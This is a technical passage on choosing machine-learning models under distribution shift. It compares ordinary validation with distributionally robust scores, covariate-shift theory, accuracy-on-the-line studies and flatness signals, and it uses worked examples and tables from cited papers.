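If the loss is 1 for a mistake and 0 for a correct answer, each model's sorted list of losses is a run of ones followed by a run of zeros. A model then passes the check against any rival that makes more mistakes. Hu, Niu and colleagues (2018) prove a stronger result for f-divergence balls in *Does Distributionally Robust Supervised Learning Give Robust Classifiers?* If the better model's worst-case error is below 100%, a lower ordinary error means a strictly lower worst-case error, and vice versa.

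In the proof, an imaginary adversary chooses the distribution in the ball that gives the model its highest error. Let $e$ be the model's ordinary error.

1. The adversary gains nothing by treating one mistake differently from another. Replacing the weights on all the mistakes by their average, and doing the same for the correct answers, leaves the error unchanged. Because $f$ is convex, this averaging can't increase the divergence.
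2. The adversary therefore chooses only one number, the new error rate $q$. The worst-case error is the largest $q$ that satisfies

$$e\,f\!\left(\frac{q}{e}\right) + (1-e)\,f\!\left(\frac{1-q}{1-e}\right) \le \rho$$

3. Now take a second model with a higher ordinary error $e'$, and let $q$ be the first model's worst-case error. If $e'$ is at least $q$, the second model's worst case is above $q$ too, because a ball with a positive radius always leaves room to raise an error that is below 100%. If $e'$ lies between $e$ and $q$, convexity settles the matter. With $q$ held fixed, the left side of the inequality is a convex function of the ordinary error. It is at most $\rho$ at $e$ and zero at $q$, so it is below $\rho$ at $e'$. The adversary has some of the allowed divergence left over and can push the second model's error above $q$.

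Suppose one classifier has an error of 5% and another 8%. For the worst fifth of the data, the adversary can multiply each classifier's share of mistakes by five. For a chi-square ball, the score is the mean loss plus a multiple of the standard deviation, which is $\sqrt{e(1-e)}$ for 0-1 losses with error rate $e$. Hu and colleagues define the chi-square divergence without the factor of one half used earlier, so their radius of 1 corresponds to $\rho$ = 0.5, where the score is $e + \sqrt{e(1-e)}$.

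| | First classifier | Second classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary error | 5% | 8% |
| Worst fifth of the data | 25% | 40% |
| Chi-square ball of radius 1 | 26.8% | 35.1% |

The gap of 15 points in the second row is just the original gap of 3 points multiplied by five, so it isn't evidence that the first classifier is much more robust. These scores also don't reveal the kind of failure that most people want robust validation to find. A classifier that is wrong about everyone in a group making up 5% of the data gets the same scores as one that makes equally many mistakes scattered evenly over the population.

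The theorem holds for scores computed on a validation set as well as for exact ones, so the two rules agree on any validation set, even a small or unrepresentative one. Hu and colleagues conclude that tuning a penalty hyperparameter by worst-case classification error over such a ball leads to the setting with the lowest ordinary error.

Hu and colleagues also prove a weaker result for robust *training*. Developers usually train on a smooth substitute for the error rate, such as cross-entropy. For binary classification, any classifier that robust training can converge to is also one that ordinary training could converge to with a steeper loss, which penalizes large losses more heavily. Robust training can therefore still produce a different classifier, but that classifier is more sensitive to outliers and does not necessarily have a lower worst-case error rate.

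### Where the equality breaks down

The theorem requires the mean loss to determine the rest of the loss distribution. This holds for 0-1 losses, where the standard deviation is a function of the error rate. Graded losses can have the same mean but very different spreads, which is why the uneven and even models switched ranks in the earlier CVaR example. The theorem also does not cover Wasserstein balls, even with 0-1 loss, because the adversary can create new mistakes by moving inputs.

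Restricting the adversary to named groups breaks the equality too. The adversary can no longer pick out mistakes and has to take each group's correct answers along with them. For a chi-square ball that can only change group proportions, Hu and colleagues derive the score

$$R + \sqrt{\delta}\,\sqrt{\sum_z p_z\,(R_z - R)^2}$$

where $p_z$ is the share of group $z$, $R_z$ is the model's error on it, $R$ is the average error and $\delta$ is the radius in their convention. The formula holds when the radius is small enough that no group's weight would become negative. Suppose the data consist of two equal groups. The classifier with 5% error has errors of 1% and 9% on them, and the one with 8% error has 8% on both. At radius 1, the first scores 5% + 4% = 9% and the second scores 8%, so the ranking reverses. The ambiguity set here is much smaller than the unrestricted ball of the same radius, yet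 only the smaller set changes the choice.

A chi-square ball over groups can rank models differently from ordinary validation only when the groups are larger than one example but smaller than the whole dataset. With a single group containing all the data, the score is the ordinary error. If every example is its own group, the grouping doesn't restrict the adversary, and the ranking is again the ordinary one. The score is therefore informative because of the developer's knowledge of which examples are likely to become more common together.

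Hu and colleagues compared the two kinds of set in training, using linear classifiers on small public datasets. On a letter-recognition task, the adversary in the test could change the proportions of the classes:

| Training method | Ordinary error | Worst-case error over class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.3% | 36.6% |
| DRO with unrestricted weights | 15.2% | 34.7% |
| DRO with weights on classes | 19.3% | 22.5% |

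If these models were the candidate pool, robust validation over class proportions would select the third, which loses 5.0 points of in-distribution accuracy and lowers worst-case error by 14.1 points. DRO with unrestricted weights had higher ordinary error than ERM in all twelve comparisons and lower worst-case error over groups in only two. DRO with weights on groups had lower worst-case error over groups than ERM in eleven of the twelve, but the test favored this method because it used the same ambiguity set as the method's training.

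Noise can also make the rules rank candidates differently when the set contains named distributions. Agarwal and Zhang give an example with squared loss in which the first distribution always produces 0.1 and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. One candidate predicts 0.3 and the other predicts 0.6.

| Prediction | Loss on first distribution | Loss on second distribution | Average | Worst case |
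|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.165 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.255 | 0.26 |

If the training data mixed the two distributions equally, ordinary validation would choose 0.3 and worst-case risk would choose 0.6. Worst-case regret would also choose 0.3, since no prediction can have a risk below 0.25 on the second distribution.

Another natural restriction lets the adversary change only the distribution of inputs, as in covariate shift. If every input has a single correct label, reweighting inputs is the same as reweighting examples, so the theorem still applies. It also applies to any raw validation set in which no two examples share an input, even when labels are noisy. The restriction has an effect only if the developer estimates the expected loss at each input, or limits the weights to a few attributes or to smooth functions of the input. Agarwal and Zhang note that f-divergence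 balls over inputs alone don't yield the simple formulas available for balls over whole examples.

The last exception is saturation. In the worst twentieth of the data, the classifiers with 5% and 8% error both have a worst-case error of 100%, so they tie. For a chi-square ball of radius $\delta$, every model with an ordinary error of at least $1/(1+\delta)$ scores 100%. That threshold is 50% at radius 1 and 5% at radius 19. The ordinary winner is always among the tied models, so a developer should break such ties by ordinary error. Breaking them at random could lower in-distribution accuracy without improving the worst-case score.

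### How much data the guarantee needs

Even when the ranking is the same, the amount of data needed for a good worst case can differ. Aigner-Horev, Rosenberg and Weiss (2026) work out the amounts in *The Sample Complexity of Distributionally Robust PAC Learning under Cressie–Read Divergences*. A PAC ("probably approximately correct") guarantee means that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the learned classifier is within $\varepsilon$ of the best one in its class, whatever the data distribution. Here $\delta$ is a failure probability, not a radius as before. The Cressie–Read divergences are the family with exponent $k$ that Duchi and Namkoong also study, and $k = 2$ gives the chi-square divergence.

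Apart from logarithmic factors, the required number of examples is proportional to

$$\max\left\{\frac{1}{\varepsilon^2},\ \frac{\rho^{1/(k-1)}}{\varepsilon^{\max(k_*,\,2)}}\right\}\big(d + \log(1/\delta)\big), \qquad k_* = \frac{k}{k-1}$$

where $d$ is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. If some classifier in the class makes no mistakes at all, the exponents fall to 1 and $k_*$. The table shows how many times as much data it takes to halve $\varepsilon$ when $\varepsilon$ is small and the radius is fixed.

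| | Ordinary error | Worst case, $k$ = 2 | Worst case, $k$ = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some classifier makes no mistakes | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| No such assumption | 4 | 4 | 8 |

The worst-case figures in the second row match Duchi and Namkoong's rates, but their analysis does not cover every class with finite VC dimension. For those classes, the previous upper bound for the chi-square ball implied 16 times as much data.

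The extra data is needed because worst-case error rises steeply when ordinary error is close to zero. At radius 1 in the convention of Hu and colleagues, an ordinary error of about 0.23% corresponds to a worst-case error of 5%, and about 0.85% corresponds to 10%. Halving the worst-case error from 10% to 5% therefore requires cutting the ordinary error to roughly a quarter.

ERM reaches these rates up to logarithmic factors, so a special robust method could save very little data. This result fits selection better than training, because Aigner-Horev and colleagues use ERM to mean strictly minimizing the number of mistakes. That is computationally hard for most model classes, so developers train on substitutes. Counting the mistakes of 50 finished models is easy, however, and ordinary validation by accuracy is ERM with the pool as the model class. A pool of $N$ models has a VC dimension of at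 most $\log_2 N$, so at most 5 for 50 models.

The analysis does not cover the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the limit as $k$ falls to 1. The worst-case ranking still equals the ordinary one in that limit, but rare mistakes raise the worst-case error much more. With $\rho$ = 0.5, the earlier example of one mistake in 10,000 has a worst-case error of about 8.6% over a Kullback–Leibler ball, compared with about 1% over a chi-square ball. Aigner-Horev and colleagues leave the amount of data needed for the Kullback–Leibler case as an open problem.

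### A correct model under covariate shift

Graded losses break the equality above, but ordinary methods still do well with them when the model class is *well-specified*, meaning that it contains the true relation between inputs and labels. Covariate shift leaves that relation unchanged. Under a loss such as the negative log-likelihood, the true model has the lowest expected loss at every input, and therefore on every distribution of inputs. If the true model is in the pool and the scores are exact, both rules choose it.

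In practice, developers have only an estimate of the true model. Ge, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation is All You Need for Well-Specified Covariate Shift*, study how good the estimate can be. Maximum likelihood chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which is ERM with the negative log-likelihood as the loss. With high probability, its excess loss on the target distribution is at most a constant times

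$$\frac{\mathrm{Tr}\big(\mathcal{I}_T\,\mathcal{I}_S^{-1}\big)\log(d/\delta)}{n}$$

where $n$ is the number of training examples and $d$ is now the number of parameters. The matrices $\mathcal{I}_S$ and $\mathcal{I}_T$ are the Fisher information of the training and target distributions. The inverse of the first measures how uncertain the estimated parameters are, and the second measures how much errors in each parameter matter on the target.

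Ge and colleagues also prove that no method using the same data can guarantee an expected excess loss below $\mathrm{Tr}(\mathcal{I}_T\mathcal{I}_S^{-1})/50n$ for every true parameter in a neighborhood. Maximum likelihood is therefore minimax optimal up to a constant factor and the logarithm in the first bound. "Minimax" here refers to the worst true parameter for fixed training and target distributions, and the bounds depend on both distributions.

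The shift can still increase the loss when ordinary training is optimal. In linear regression with ten independent inputs, each with variance 1, the trace is 10 when the distributions match. If the average input moves by a distance of 10, the trace becomes $10^2 + 10 = 110$, so the bound on excess loss is eleven times as high. Robust training could reduce this by at most a constant factor.

The theorem requires several conditions:

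- Only the distribution of inputs changes.
- The class contains the true relation and has a fixed, finite number of parameters.
- The loss is smooth in the parameters and has a single minimum. (The second part can sometimes be relaxed.)
- The training inputs carry information about every parameter.
- The sample is large enough. In the linear example, the threshold grows from the order of $d$ under a small shift to the order of $d^3$ under a very large one.

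The theorem does not require a limit on how much more common an input may be in the target distribution than in training. The usual correction for covariate shift, which weights training examples by how much more common their inputs are in the target, does need such a limit in the paper's analysis. When the model is well-specified, the upper bound for the weighted method is at least as high as the bound for plain maximum likelihood.

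This result concerns fitting a single model class. It does not guarantee that ordinary validation will choose a well-specified candidate over a misspecified one with a similar score. Ge and colleagues argue that the well-specified case is increasingly relevant because large models are expressive enough to contain nearly any relation. But the theorem does not apply to models that become more expressive by having no fixed number of parameters. Ge and colleagues cite a proof that ERM is suboptimal under covariate shift for one such class.

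Zamolodtchikov (2026), in *A Minimax Theory of Nonparametric Regression Under Covariate Shift*, shows how the difficulty then depends on coverage. The method predicts from nearby training examples and varies the number of neighbors with the local density of the data. Using only training-distribution data, and apart from logarithmic factors, its squared error shrinks at a rate that can be made as close as desired to

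$$n^{-\min\left(\gamma^*,\ 2\beta/(2\beta+d)\right)}$$

where $\beta$ describes the smoothness of the true relation, $d$ is the number of inputs, and $\gamma^*$ is lower when more of the target lies where training data are sparse. With one input and $\beta$ = 1, good coverage gives an exponent of 2/3, so halving the error takes about 2.8 times as much data. With $\gamma^*$ = 1/3, it takes about 8 times as much. Ordinary validation could easily choose a poor number of neighbors for such a target, because most validation examples come from the dense regions.

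### A model that is almost correct

A large model class may also come close to the truth without containing it. Amortila, Cao and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Misspecified Regression with Applications to Reinforcement Learning*, show that ERM can then fail to choose the best model for the target. They assume that some model in the class is within $\varepsilon$ of the true relation at every input, and that no input is more than $C$ times as common in the target as in training. That model's squared error on the target is at most $\varepsilon^2$, but ERM can choose a model whose squared error there is almost $C\varepsilon^2$, even with unlimited data. They call this *misspecification amplification*.

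The proof uses a class of just two models, so it is also an example of model selection. The numbers below assume that $\varepsilon$ = 0.05, $C$ = 100, and the target consists entirely of a region that contains 1% of the training inputs.

| | Distance from truth on 99% of training inputs | Distance from truth on the other 1% | Squared error in training | Squared error on target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
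| Steady model | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| Uneven model | 0 | 0.49 | 0.0024 | 0.24 |

Ordinary validation selects the uneven model, and more validation data would only make that choice more certain. The selection regret is about 0.24, nearly a hundred times the steady model's error. If the labels contain no noise, CVaR with $\alpha$ = 1% selects the steady model and raises the in-distribution squared error by only 0.0001.

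Amortila and colleagues propose *disagreement-based regression*, which can be used without knowing the target. It compares each pair of models only on the inputs where their predictions differ by at least a threshold, such as $3\varepsilon$, and chooses the model whose largest excess loss against any other model is lowest. Here the two models differ by more than 0.15 only in the 1% region, where the steady model is better, so the method chooses the steady model. In general, the squared error on the target is at most $17\varepsilon^2$ plus a term that shrinks as the amount of data grows.

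The method does not appear computationally feasible for large model classes. This obstacle largely disappears in model selection, where a pool of 50 finished models has only 1,225 pairs to compare. The guarantee still requires one candidate to be close to the truth everywhere, and a pool may contain no such model.

### Checks a developer can make

A developer can test for these cases before setting up robust validation.

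| Situation | Check | When ordinary validation is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Only the proportions of known groups may change | Compare candidates within each group | The ordinary winner has the lowest error in every group, or at least the lowest maximum |
| CVaR or an f-divergence ball over individual examples, with mistakes as the loss | Look for worst-case scores of 100% | Always, with ties broken by ordinary error |
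| The same sets with a graded loss | Sort each model's losses and compare them position by position | The ordinary winner's loss is no higher at any position |
| Only the inputs may change | Look for systematic errors where training data are sparse | One candidate has no such errors anywhere the target may reach, and it wins clearly |

The last check is the weakest because it can't prove that a model is correct. It works best alongside a limit on the size of the shift. If no input becomes more than $C$ times as common, a model's expected loss on the target is at most $C$ times its in-distribution loss. Since losses aren't negative, the same bound applies to selection regret. For a classifier with 5% error and $C$ = 2, the bound is 10%. For the uneven model, $C$ = 2 would limit the squared error to 0.0048, while $C$ = 100 raises the bound to 0.24, the value in the table.

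Systematic errors are easier to find if the developer knows where to look. Suppose the labels in the last example have noise with a standard deviation of 1. Of 10,000 validation examples, about 100 fall in the 1% region, so the average error there has a standard error of about 0.1. The uneven model's error of 0.49 would stand out in that average, although it would barely affect the overall score. The developer can find the region without labels by comparing the two models' predictions, which differ by at least 0.44 there and by 0.05 elsewhere. If the target contains inputs that never occur in training, the developer could still use unlabeled examples of them to see that the models disagree, but couldn't tell from the validation data which model is right.

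## Whether ordinary validation ranks models correctly after a shift

The theorems on equal rankings compare two scores on the same validation data. Neither score is accuracy on the target distribution, which the developer can't measure in advance. Ordinary validation can still work well when a shift lowers every model's accuracy, as long as the model that ranks first on the validation data also ranks first, or nearly first, on the target.

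### Harder data and reordered models

*Rank transfer* is how well the order of the candidate models on validation data matches their order on the target data. The usual measure is Spearman correlation, which is 1 if the orders are the same, -1 if they are reversed, and near 0 if they are unrelated. The table shows an invented pool of five models under three shifts.

| | Validation error | Error after first shift | Error after second shift | Error after third shift |
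|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4% | 20% | 9% | 10.4% |
| Model 2 | 5% | 22% | 8% | 10.3% |
| Model 3 | 6% | 25% | 7% | 10.2% |
| Model 4 | 7% | 26% | 10% | 10.1% |
| Model 5 | 8% | 30% | 12% | 10.0% |
| Rank transfer | | 1 | 0.6 | -1 |
| Selection regret | | 0 | 2 points | 0.4 points |

When there are no ties, the Spearman correlation between two rankings of $n$ models is $1 - 6\sum d^2/(n(n^2-1))$, where $d$ is the difference between a model's two ranks. The second shift swaps models 1 and 3, so the squared differences add up to 8 and the correlation is 1 − 48/120 = 0.6.

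The first shift more than triples every model's error, but ordinary validation still picks the best model. The second is milder, but the model picked by validation is 2 points worse than the best one. The third reverses the whole ranking, but the models perform so similarly that choosing the wrong one makes little difference. Rank transfer alone therefore doesn't measure the harm, and it helps to know the selection regret too.

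Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, tried to change the models' ranking by making the target data harder. In a drug-response dataset, they moved the examples on which all their models did poorly toward the target set and the easier ones toward the validation set. Rank transfer rose to 0.83 and 0.71 in two runs, from an average of 0.19 with the original split. The models mostly did poorly on the same examples, so moving those examples lowered all the scores by similar amounts. The test shows that a shift can make target data harder without reordering the models. It can't show how often natural shifts preserve the ranking, because the new split was based on the models' own errors.

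A more gradual test gave a similar result. Using a dataset on how easily drugs pass through intestinal cells, Nagarsekar and colleagues moved the target inputs further from the training inputs in steps. The squared error of the model chosen by validation rose from 0.354 with no shift to 0.834 with the largest shift, while rank transfer fell only from 0.52 to 0.40.

### Accuracy on the line

For several years, the main evidence for ordinary validation came from *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021), which plotted the accuracy of many models before and after a shift. On many datasets, the points lay close to a straight line with a positive slope, so models with higher in-distribution accuracy generally had higher accuracy after the shift too.

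The line is straightest on a *probit scale*, which replaces an accuracy with $\Phi^{-1}(\text{accuracy})$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The relation is then

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{target accuracy}) \approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{in-distribution accuracy}) + b$$

With $a$ = 1 and $b$ = -1, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy has 61% accuracy on the target, and a model with 95% has 74%. A 5-point gain before the shift therefore corresponds to a 13-point gain after it.

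Such a line can arise in a simple case. Suppose two classes form mirror-image clouds around the origin, with equal normal noise in every direction. A linear classifier through the origin then has accuracy $\Phi(m)$, where $m$ is the distance from a class center to the boundary divided by the standard deviation of the noise. If the shift doubles the noise, $m$ halves for every classifier, so they all lie on a line with slope 1/2 and their order can't change. If the shift instead moves the class centers in some direction, it may reduce one classifier's accuracy more than another's, and the points scatter.

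Even a very strong correlation across hundreds of models may be of little help in ranking a developer's shortlist. The correlation is high partly because the models range from poor to excellent. If the points scatter around the line by about one percentage point and the five best candidates are within half a point of each other, the scatter mostly determines their order on the target. Selection regret will usually be small in that case, because it also comes from the scatter.

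Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) had already used the trend to define *effective robustness* in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*. It is a model's target accuracy minus the accuracy that the trend predicts from its in-distribution accuracy:

$$\text{effective robustness}(f) = \text{acc}_T(f) - \beta\big(\text{acc}_P(f)\big)$$

where $\beta$ is the curve fitted to ordinary models. Among the 204 image classifiers they tested, most methods intended to improve robustness gave little effective robustness to natural shifts. Training on larger and more varied data sometimes did.

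Effective robustness isn't a good rule for choosing a model. On the line above, a model with 90% in-distribution accuracy and 66% target accuracy has an effective robustness of about 5 points. A model with 95% and 74% has none, but it is 8 points more accurate on the target. The measure is more useful as a warning that ordinary validation may rank the candidates incorrectly, which can happen only when their effective robustness differs.

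### When models memorize wrong labels

Miller and colleagues had already found weaker correlations for some artificial image corruptions and for a dataset of tissue slides from different hospitals. In *ID and OOD performance are sometimes inversely correlated on real-world datasets*, Teney, Lin and colleagues (2023) found datasets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy did worse after the shift. They argued that earlier studies could miss such cases by comparing too narrow a selection of models. Choosing by in-distribution accuracy on such datasets rules out the models that do best on the target.

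*Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that one cause of misranking after a shift is wrong labels in the training data combined with features that are irrelevant to the task. If an image of a school is labeled "airport", a model can't fit that label using the features that identify schools, so it has to use some accidental detail of the image. With enough wrong labels, a model that fits its training data perfectly relies on many accidental details, and a shift can change all of them at once.

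One study tested this on satellite images by adding both a misleading link between region and label and label noise at a rate of 0.5. The experiment included more than 400 trained networks with different architectures, widths, learning rates and weight penalties.

| Training labels | Fit to training data | Relation between accuracy before and after the shift |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Perfect | Positive |
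| Noisy | Perfect | Negative |
| Noisy | Imperfect, for example because of early stopping | Positive but weaker |

The misleading link alone was therefore not enough to reverse the relation. The same reversal appeared on a dataset of colored handwritten digits as the label noise increased. The satellite experiment used an extreme noise rate of 0.5, so it shows that the reversal can happen but doesn't establish that it is common.

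Sanyal and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error of a linear classifier after a shift that changes only the irrelevant features. Suppose the classifier gives weight to $m$ of those features, and each of these weights has a size between $\tau$ and $M$. Let $\gamma$ measure how strongly the average shift pushes against the weights, $\sigma$ how much the shift varies at random in each feature, and $C$ the highest score of any example in the positive class. If $C$ is at most $\tau\gamma m$, the shift flips the prediction for an example that the classifier puts in the positive class with a probability of at least

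$$1 - e^{-\Gamma}, \qquad \Gamma = \frac{m\,(\tau\gamma - C/m)^2}{2\sigma^2M^2}$$

With weights of 0.1, $\gamma$ = 0.5, $\sigma$ = 1 and $C$ = 2, the bound is 22% when the model uses 50 irrelevant features and 99% when it uses 100. Each feature has only a small effect, but the effects add up because the shift pushes them all in the same direction.

Ordinary validation can favor models trained on more data even when they are less accurate after a shift. In simulations with one useful feature, 299 irrelevant features and label noise, larger training sets raised in-distribution accuracy but lowered accuracy after the shift. The larger sets contained more wrong labels, which led the fitted classifier to use more irrelevant features. Without label noise, larger training sets raised both accuracies.

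Sanyal and colleagues argue that a shift that points even slightly against the classifier's weights is enough for their bound, but in their simulations, accuracy before and after the shift were inversely related only when the average shift was within 45 degrees of the direction that hurts the classifier most. Two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost at right angles, so an arbitrary shift is unlikely to be that closely aligned. A more plausible source of such a shift is a misleading cue that is strong in the training data and weaker or absent in the target data, and both image experiments included one.

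### Whether the benchmarks test for misleading cues

If a cue's relationship to the label reverses in a benchmark's target data, models that rely on the cue more should score higher before the shift and lower after it. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that a benchmark isn't testing for harmful reliance on misleading cues if accuracy before the shift has a strong positive correlation with accuracy after it. They find such a correlation in most popular benchmarks.

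By this argument, a developer can't conclude from the correlation between in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy that misleading cues are rarely a problem, because the benchmarks behind that finding may not contain shifts that would expose such cues. The correlation is still useful to a developer whose target data resemble one of those benchmarks.

A second paper, *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), presents a method that searches the target data for subsets on which models with higher in-distribution accuracy do worse. The method found such subsets in widely used benchmarks, some containing more than half of the target examples.

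An invented case shows how the average can hide them. Suppose the target data consist of a large part and a small part.

| | In-distribution accuracy | Large part (80% of target) | Small part (20% of target) | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model E | 90% | 70% | 60% | 68% |
| Model F | 95% | 80% | 50% | 74% |

Model F is better than Model E before the shift and on average after it, so the two lie on a rising line when average performance after the shift is plotted against performance before it. On the small part of the shifted data, the order reverses and E is better. Ordinary validation correctly picks F for a developer who cares about the target average, but one who cares about the worst part would prefer E. A search over many subsets will find some reversals by chance, so a reversal is more convincing if it also appears in models that the search didn't use.

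### Forty-eight models per pool in biology

Most studies of accuracy on the line describe correlations across models, but Nagarsekar and colleagues studied selection directly. They trained simple neural networks with 48 combinations of learning rate, weight penalty, dropout (randomly switching units off during training), width and depth, then applied every selection rule to the same 48 models. They repeated this 20 or 30 times for each task, with new combinations each time.

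The tasks had different kinds of shift. In one, the networks predicted how easily a drug molecule passes through intestinal cells, and in another, how readily it dissolves in fat. Some of the test sets for these two tasks contained only molecules whose core structure, or *scaffold*, did not occur in training. In the drug-response task, none of the test drugs appeared in training. One protein task, Amylase, split variants of an enzyme by the position of their mutations. In the other, Hydrophobic Core, the networks trained on variants with below-median fitness (a score for how well the protein works) and were tested on variants above the median.

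Rank transfer ranged from 0.44 to 0.77 on the molecular tasks, and was 0.19 on drug response, 0.01 on Amylase and -0.10 on Hydrophobic Core. The table compares the median squared error on the target for three ways of choosing a model. The units differ between tasks, so errors can only be compared within a row.

| Task | Rank transfer | Random choice | Ordinary validation | Best in pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
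| Solubility in fat, new scaffolds | 0.72 | 0.535 | 0.495 | 0.477 |
| Drug response, new drugs | 0.19 | 0.730 | 0.709 | 0.667 |
| Amylase | 0.01 | 2.51 | 2.58 | 1.47 |
| Hydrophobic Core | -0.10 | 23.05 | 22.92 | 20.58 |

Nagarsekar and colleagues designed the first row to make validation fail. They drew the validation molecules from the training distribution, so only the test molecules were unfamiliar. In the usual scaffold split, the validation molecules also have unfamiliar scaffolds, which resembles the held-out-domain rule that Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested. In their split, choosing a model by validation score still achieved about 70% of the possible improvement over a random choice. On Hydrophobic Core, it achieved about 5%.

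These figures exclude networks in which most hidden units had stopped responding to any training example. On Amylase, that left a median of only 11 of the 48 candidates. With all 48 included, rank transfer on Amylase was -0.75, because the inactive networks did badly on validation but had low squared error on the target. The result for Amylase therefore depends heavily on which failed training runs are included.

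### Why extrapolation favored a different model

On Hydrophobic Core, every test variant was fitter than the fittest training variant, so the networks had to predict values higher than any in their training data. All the candidates did this badly, with typical errors almost five times the standard deviation of the training values, though some had smaller errors than others.

The best model on the target typically had about twice the learning rate and four times the width of the model selected by validation, with less dropout. These differences were consistent across repetitions. The validation data came from the same low range as the training data, so being able to predict high values did not improve a model's validation score. More validation data from the same range would not have fixed this.

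Extending a hyperparameter search from 8 to 48 trials improved target performance on tasks where the validation ranking carried over to the target. On Hydrophobic Core, the extra trials found models with better in-distribution validation scores, but target performance did not improve.

Choosing the smallest network beat validation on Hydrophobic Core. Several networks in each pool often shared the smallest size, and the rule took the first of them, so its other settings were effectively random. Those settings happened to be closer to the best model's than the ones validation selected. The best model was wider, so this result doesn't show that small models extrapolate better.

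### Flatness and other signals from training

If validation data come from the wrong distribution, a developer might try to judge the trained network itself. The best-known approach is to measure *flatness*. A network is at a flat minimum if small changes to its weights raise its training loss only a little, and at a sharp minimum if they raise it a lot. Researchers have long associated flat minima with good performance on new data. The usual measures of flatness come from the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss with respect to the weights. Its largest eigenvalue gives the curvature in the steepest direction, and its trace adds up the curvature over all directions.

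Nagarsekar and colleagues compared the largest eigenvalue with a cheaper signal of their own:

$$P(h) = \max_{B}\ \frac{1}{L}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{\|A_{\ell,B}\|_F^2}{|B|\,w_\ell}$$

Here $A_{\ell,B}$ contains the outputs of hidden layer $\ell$ on a batch $B$ of training examples, $w_\ell$ is the width of that layer and $L$ is the number of hidden layers. The signal is the mean squared output per unit, averaged over layers, in the batch where this average is highest. A bound on the curvature of the last layer motivated the signal, but the bound does not cover dividing by width or averaging over layers.

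Ranking candidates by validation and the new signal together significantly reduced the target error on three of the four main tasks. On Hydrophobic Core, where validation was least reliable, it significantly increased the error, by a median of 0.73, although they had expected such signals to help most there. After they removed the inactive networks, only the improvement on the first task in the table and the harm on Hydrophobic Core remained significant.

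One reason is that these signals are meant to predict the *generalization gap*, which is the target loss minus the training loss. The developer wants a low target loss, which also depends on the training loss. Suppose one model has a training loss of 0.10 and a gap of 0.30, and another has a training loss of 0.35 and a gap of 0.15. A developer who used a perfect measure of the gap to choose between them would pick the second model, whose target loss is 0.50, over the first, whose target loss is 0.40.

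The signals didn't measure the gap very well, either. After adjusting for architecture and learning rate, the new signal correlated with the gap at 0.16 to 0.35 on the molecular tasks, but at -0.30 on Hydrophobic Core. Curvature was also misleading on Hydrophobic Core. Among networks with the same architecture, those at sharper minima had *lower* target error, with a correlation of -0.76, so the flattest network was one of the worst.

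Low curvature and low activity can also mean that a network has learned almost nothing. On Amylase, the new signal appeared to beat validation in all 20 repetitions when every network stayed in the pool. But the typical network it chose had 99.8% of its hidden units inactive and predicted nearly the same value, close to the training average, for every protein variant. It would not have helped a biologist find the most promising variants. Its squared error was low because almost none of the working networks did better than predicting the training average.

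These networks were small and used fixed descriptions of molecules and proteins, so the results may not carry over to large pretrained models. Their error on one of the molecular tasks was well above the best published results. High error matters less when comparing selection rules than when comparing models, as long as the pool contains better and worse candidates.

Measures of flatness did better on images. In *Generalization Measures under Controlled Covariate Shift*, Nakai, Fadhloun and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of image classifier on CIFAR-10 and tested them on corrupted and perturbed versions of its images. Measures of sharpness (the opposite of flatness) and of how strongly the loss responds to small changes in the input were among the best individual predictors of generalization. The best family of measures depended on the architecture, and a measure that did well on clean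 images did not necessarily do well on altered ones.

Nakai and colleagues scored each signal by whether it found a model with a small gap between training accuracy and accuracy on the altered images. They note that such a model may not be the most accurate on those images. In their main analysis, they limit this problem by keeping only models with a cross-entropy loss of at most 0.01. A misclassified example has a loss of at least 0.69, so these models can be wrong on at most about 1.4% of the examples used to calculate the loss. When training accuracy is almost equal across the pool, the model with the smallest gap is also nearly the most accurate after the shift. But they did not set the threshold in advance, and a real pool may contain models that fit the training data less closely.

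Guiroy, Richter and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Coherence*, take a different approach, using a few unlabeled target examples to choose a checkpoint. They track a network's internal activations during training, on both training-distribution data and the target examples. They stop when the two sets of activations begin to move in opposite directions, which they take as a sign that further training is starting to hurt the target task. They report good choices with as few as five target examples. This could help with the kind of failure seen on Hydrophobic Core, but only once the developer has some examples from the target.

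### Learning rates and architectures in medical images

Even when validation doesn't select the best setting for the target data, the setting it selects may perform almost as well. Kutlusan and Li (2026), in *Medical Image Segmentation*, trained models to outline polyps, breast lesions and skin lesions, then tested them on images from other datasets, most from other institutions. They scored each outline by its Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true outlines, divided by the sum of their areas.

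In five of six hyperparameter searches that selected by validation score alone, the setting with the best validation score was not the best on at least one test set. This is less serious than it sounds, because a setting with a 70% chance of being best on each of three independent test sets would be best on all three only 34% of the time.

Their search over learning rates for polyps shows how small the problem was. All three test sets below come from outside the training distribution.

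| Learning rate | Validation | CVC-ColonDB | ETIS | CVC-T | Average of the three test sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.896 | 0.720 | 0.687 | 0.863 | 0.757 |
| 0.01 | 0.887 | 0.726 | 0.651 | 0.856 | 0.744 |
| 0.0003 | 0.883 | 0.689 | 0.660 | 0.859 | 0.736 |
| 0.003 | 0.871 | 0.729 | 0.569 | 0.827 | 0.709 |

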